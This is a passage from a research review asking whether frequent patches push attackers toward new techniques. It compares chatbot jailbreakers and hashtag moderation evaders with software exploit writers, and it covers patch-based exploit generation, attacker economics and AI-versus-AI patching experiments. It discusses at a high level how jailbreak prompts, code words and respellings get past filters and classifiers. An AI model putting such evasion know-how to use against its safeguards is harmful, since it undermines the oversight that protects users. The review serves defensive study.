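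With one kind of misspelling, the model GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements at the highest level of alteration. Code words were more effective, and an average of 2.7 per sentence was enough to get half the statements past the model. But after a single code word, the same model recovered the original only 40% of the time, so the statements became hard to understand before they reliably escaped detection. Fillies and colleagues used models in place of human readers, though, and members of a close community would understand far more of their own code.

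A smarter filter could therefore push people from respellings to code words, a different technique, while shrinking the audience for each post. That would increase diversity and reduce harm. Fillies and colleagues changed the sentences themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether real users would make the effort.

### Hashtag users and jailbreakers

Like jailbreakers, people who evade moderation often share their methods in public. *'Just a little hack'* (Gillett, Gray and Valdovinos Kaye, 2024) studies YouTube videos and Reddit threads in which Facebook users discuss how to get round the site's rules. An Instagram user who learns a respelled hashtag this way can test it at once by typing it into the search box. Jailbreakers can test a prompt just as quickly, but a chatbot's answers vary, so users of "Do Anything Now" often couldn't tell a patch from bad luck. Searching for a blocked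 hashtag usually gives a clearer result, so hashtag users should respond to a block faster and be less likely to replace a tag that still works.

A jailbreak can work for one person who never shares it, but a hashtag is useless until other people search for it. Every new spelling divides the audience, which gives users a reason to settle on a few and may explain why so many of the 672 variants were rare. A successful tag also can't stay secret for long, because users who want strangers to find it must let Instagram see it too. The makers of the "Anarchy" jailbreaks, by contrast, could ask people not to repost their prompts.

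Instagram's block was also very narrow. It applied to particular words, and users could escape it by changing a single letter, so few of them needed to find a new technique. The closest parallel is ChatGPT's safeguard of November 2023, which users could sometimes evade by rewording their prompts. Anthropic's June 2026 classifier for Fable 5 is broader because it targets a technique rather than particular words. The Instagram evidence therefore gives little indication of how people would respond to a patch like Anthropic's.

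## Software patches and the timing of new exploits

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to take over the computer it runs on. An exploit is the code or data that takes advantage of the mistake, and a software patch removes the mistake. Software makers usually publish patches with dates, so software is a natural place to study how update frequency affects attacks. Attackers now use exploits much sooner than they did in 2018, but there is little evidence that patches push them towards new kinds of attack. None of the studies below compares companies that patch on different schedules.

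The best-known patch schedule is Microsoft's, with a regular patch day on the second Tuesday of each month. Dale Peterson's *automatic patch based exploit generation* (2008) observed that many security researchers were busy around that day taking patches apart to create exploits.

### What a patch reveals

Many vulnerabilities exist because a program doesn't check its input properly. The usual patch adds the missing check, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the mistake was. An input that fails the new check will probably trigger the vulnerability in the old version.

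Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this reasoning in 2008 in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their system found the checks that a patch added, calculated which inputs would fail them, and tested those inputs on the old program. It produced an exploit for each of five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. It could also generate variants of an exploit by looking for more inputs that failed the same check.

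Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the generated inputs were not working exploits and that the system automated only one of many steps. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Their method also didn't cover patches that fix a flaw without adding a check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that patches reveal information, but not that criminals in 2008 could attack within minutes of a patch's release.

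A patch can help attackers because people install it at different times. Brumley and colleagues cite a finding that it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check for a new Windows patch, so an attacker who received it early could attack computers that didn't have it yet.

A simple example shows what the schedule might change. Suppose a company fixes 60 flaws a year, attackers need 3 days to turn a patch into an exploit, and customers need 10 days to install it. Each flaw is then open to a patch-derived exploit for 7 days. If the company releases the fixes in monthly batches, these dangerous periods cover 84 days of the year. If it releases each fix separately, about every six days, at least one flaw is always open. Either way, attackers can build the same 60 exploits, and the total exposure is 420 flaw-days. The schedule changes when attackers are busy but not how much they can invent.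 (These numbers are invented, and real customers might install patches more slowly if they arrived every six days.)

Jailbreakers usually can't study a patch this way, because AI companies change models and classifiers on their own servers and don't give customers a copy. Jailbreakers have to learn from blocked requests instead. A patch to a hosted model also reaches most users at once, but not developers who stay on an older version.

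### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured what happens when a vulnerability becomes public. They took malicious files that Symantec's antivirus software had linked to known vulnerabilities and searched for them in download records from 11 million computers. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Attacks on 15 of these had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

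After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the vulnerability. The number of different malicious files detected each day grew by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repacking the same malware could account for all of this. They think other malware authors were reusing exploits that had already proved effective. If so, most of the increase came from copying exploits that existed before the disclosure.

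Some of the increase after disclosure may come from the counting method, because the earlier figures come from download records and the later ones from antivirus detections. The search of the download records also required an exact match, so it would have missed early copies of malware that changed its own code. Companies often release a patch on the day of disclosure or soon afterwards, so the data can't show how much attackers learned from the patch and how much from the announcement.

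Attackers may also hurry when they expect a patch. In 2011 someone sent the file used in an attack on the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the vulnerability became public. Bilge and Dumitras interpret this as an attempt to use the exploit as much as possible while it still worked. A predictable patch schedule could encourage this, or encourage attackers to start just after a patch day, when the next one is a month away. In both cases the attacker already has the exploit, and the patch affects only the timing of its use.

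### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, used data from the same Symantec research platform but emphasised how slowly attackers adopt new exploits. They argue that building an exploit is expensive while reusing one costs almost nothing, so criminals who attack many computers should delay building the next one.

In their model, an exploit works on a share θ of N computers, and owners patch at a rate λ. After time t, the number of vulnerable computers is

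Nθe^(−λt)

They cite research showing that it can take more than six months for patches to reach 90% of vulnerable systems. If it took exactly six months, half the targets would be gone after about 55 days and 99% after a year. The attacker should introduce a new exploit at time

T* = (1/δ) ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ))ΔθN]

Here C is the cost of building the exploit, r is the revenue from each computer, Δθ is the additional share of computers the new exploit would reach, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The delay is longer when the exploit is expensive and shorter when it would reach many more computers. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new computers, so Allodi and colleagues predict that attackers will mostly use one exploit per version. They also predict delays of more than 100 days, though that figure depends on a range for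 δ that they took from general economic research.

In the formula, faster patching (a higher λ) reduces the amount subtracted inside the brackets, which lengthens the delay before the next exploit. This is surprising because the old exploit stops paying sooner, which we might expect to bring the next one forward. Allodi and colleagues describe their attackers in roughly these terms. But faster patching would also shorten the life of the new exploit, making it a worse investment. The model therefore doesn't clearly support the idea that faster patches speed up invention.

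To test their predictions, the team analysed about 2.3 million records, each describing two attacks on similar computers and the time between them. The second attack usually targeted the same vulnerability as the first. It became more likely to target a different one only after about 800 days, and even at 1,000 days about 20% of attacks used the same exploit.

The main exception was a pair of vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7, disclosed 98 days apart. The second exploit was essentially the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed. Attackers were willing to add an exploit when it took almost no effort, and rewording a jailbreak takes similarly little.

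The delays are indirect evidence, because Allodi and colleagues measured when attacks arrived, not when exploits were finished, and didn't match the attacks with patch dates. Some old exploits may also have stayed in circulation because sending them was free, even if they rarely worked any more. The team acknowledges that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern even if attackers weren't avoiding work. Their model also leaves out spies and other attackers who pursue a few valuable targets.

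*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version by two members of the team, is closer to the claim that updates cause new attacks. It proposes that attackers build exploits in response to new software versions, not newly disclosed vulnerabilities. In the later data, however, attackers moved to a different vulnerability in another version much less often than they repeated an old attack. For office software, the team found no such moves.

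Sellers of jailbroken chatbots fit the work-averse description well, since most seem to copy public prompts. But a patch to a hosted model can stop a jailbreak from working for all their customers on the same day, so they have to respond sooner.

### When reacting works as well as planning

Security experts often advise companies to look for weaknesses instead of waiting for attacks. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, showed mathematically that a company that reacts to attacks can sometimes do about as well.

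In their model, an attacker moves through a system in steps, such as from a web server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive to attack. The attacker can see this division. The reactive defender begins with no knowledge of the system and discovers a step only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget to the steps the attacker used.

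Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows the whole system from the start but has to commit to one fixed plan. On average, the reactive defender lets the attacker make at most this much more profit per attack:

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + m)/T

With 100 possible steps and an average ease of defending a step equal to 1, the extra profit is at most 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. The defender has to learn from the whole history of attacks, because moving the entire budget to the step attacked most recently leaves the other steps open.

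The result depends on four assumptions, which suit jailbreaks to different degrees.

| Assumption | Does it hold for jailbreaks? |
|---|---|
| The defender can survive any single attack | Yes for rude answers, but not for serious help with a biological weapon |
| The defender can move resources without a penalty | Partly. Classifiers are quicker to change than the main model, but new filters can cause false positives |
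| The defender sees every attack afterwards | Often not. A successful jailbreak may look harmless, and the developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model |
| More spending makes an attack gradually harder | No for a narrow patch, which can stop one prompt and leave others untouched |

Barth and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption doesn't describe individual patches. They were modelling a manager who divides staff and money among many problems, for whom the effects of separate patches combine into a slope. Their model could describe how an AI company divides its safety budget, but not how a jailbreaker reacts to one classifier update.

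The theory also assumes that all the attack steps exist from the start, so the attacker never invents new ones and only the defender has to discover them. If the attacker took a step the defender hadn't seen every time, the reactive defender would still do nearly as well as the best fixed plan, but only because no fixed plan can protect thousands of steps on a limited budget. Unlike the retraining tests on jailbreak detectors, the theory doesn't compare update schedules, because its defender adjusts after every attack.

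### Exploitation times in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have become much faster since the Symantec data. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that, by Google's estimates, the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains that the negative number means attackers routinely begin exploiting vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

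If an attack came before the patch, the patch can't have provoked it, and the attack may well have prompted the patch. But the average doesn't rule out fast reactions to other patches. If attackers exploited two vulnerabilities 60 days before they were patched and eight others 6 days after, the mean would be about −7 days, even though eight of the ten attacks followed a patch.

The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 also shows attackers speeding up. Between 2024 and 2025, the median time for a vulnerability to reach the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. The number of newly disclosed, serious vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146. Even so, attackers exploited only 0.8% of disclosed vulnerabilities in 2025, which fits Allodi and colleagues' view that attackers ignore most available vulnerabilities.

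*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Bilge and Dumitras earlier found exploits for 42% of vulnerabilities within 30 days of disclosure. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one left out vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure and covered only malware on Windows computers. But the difference is toward faster exploitation, as in the other figures.

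Defenders remain much slower. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch a vulnerability that attackers are known to exploit. An attacker who has an exploit within a week can therefore often use it for months before needing another.

AI is making exploits cheaper to build. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an attack on print-management software that began on 31 August. One person directed several hundred AI agents, which wrote exploits for two bugs disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign used a cheap open-weight model and reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang wrote for an investment firm's newsletter, but the details come from the security company GreyNoise.

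When exploits get cheaper, C falls and the delay in Allodi and colleagues' formula shortens. Their estimate of 800 days comes from a time when people did most of this work by hand, so it is probably a poor guide to attackers with AI agents. But faster work on disclosed bugs doesn't necessarily produce new techniques. The agents in the August campaign exploited flaws that others had already found and published.

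### AI attackers against AI defenders

AI can also write the patches. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in five software environments. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded. The last column of the table gives scores, from 0 to 1, from separate tests in which several AI systems repaired the same software.

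| Environment | Rounds | Attacker wins | Average repair score in separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 47 | 0.50 |
| B | 21 | 21 | 0.38 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 14 | 14 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 22 | 22 | 0.08 |

The rounds were not independent trials, because the same agents continued from one round to the next and carried the altered software with them. The results therefore don't show that an AI attacker has a 98% chance of defeating any given patch. The full experiment had 576 rounds in 84 histories, or about seven rounds each. A defender that misunderstood the flaw at the start and kept building on the same bad repair could lose seven rounds through one mistake. The attacker could also reuse what it had learned in earlier rounds.

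The attacker also won without a successful exploit if the defender's repair stopped the program from building or working properly. Forty-seven of the rounds took place in environments C, D0 and D1, where AI systems had scored close to zero on repairs even without an opponent adapting to them. Many of the defender's defeats in those rounds may reflect poor repairs more than clever attacks.

Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, and the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it. This shows that an AI attacker can use the information in a patch, as Brumley and colleagues' system did. But the attackers could always see the patch, whereas jailbreakers can't when they attack a hosted model.

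Results were less extreme in another part of the study, where at least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests (about 18%) after a defender had stopped the original. These tests aren't independent either, and some used unfinished repairs. The study can't show whether patches made the attacks more varied, because it didn't count how many different techniques the attackers used and had no comparison in which they faced unchanged software for the same number of rounds.

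### Reuse, targets and invention

Patches and disclosures most clearly affect how soon attackers reuse an exploit. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited vulnerabilities in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches arrived in late July 2025. Three more groups began exploiting them afterwards. These later groups may have studied the patches, copied the earlier attacks or learned from the publicity, but they were attacking vulnerabilities that others had already exploited.

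Attackers also choose targets where defences are weaker. According to Google Cloud, some espionage groups concentrate on routers and other network equipment because these devices usually lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. These groups are responding to monitoring, though, so their choice doesn't show that faster patching would drive attackers elsewhere.

The evidence that patches lead to new kinds of attack is much weaker. An exploit for a new vulnerability often relies on a familiar type of mistake. Heldt and colleagues also tested AI systems on 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws, 143 of which involved reading or writing outside the memory a program should use. Each flaw needed its own exploit, so a count of exploits overstates the number of techniques, as a count of malware files does.

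None of this isolates the effect of cadence, because attackers also gained better tools and more targets over the same years.
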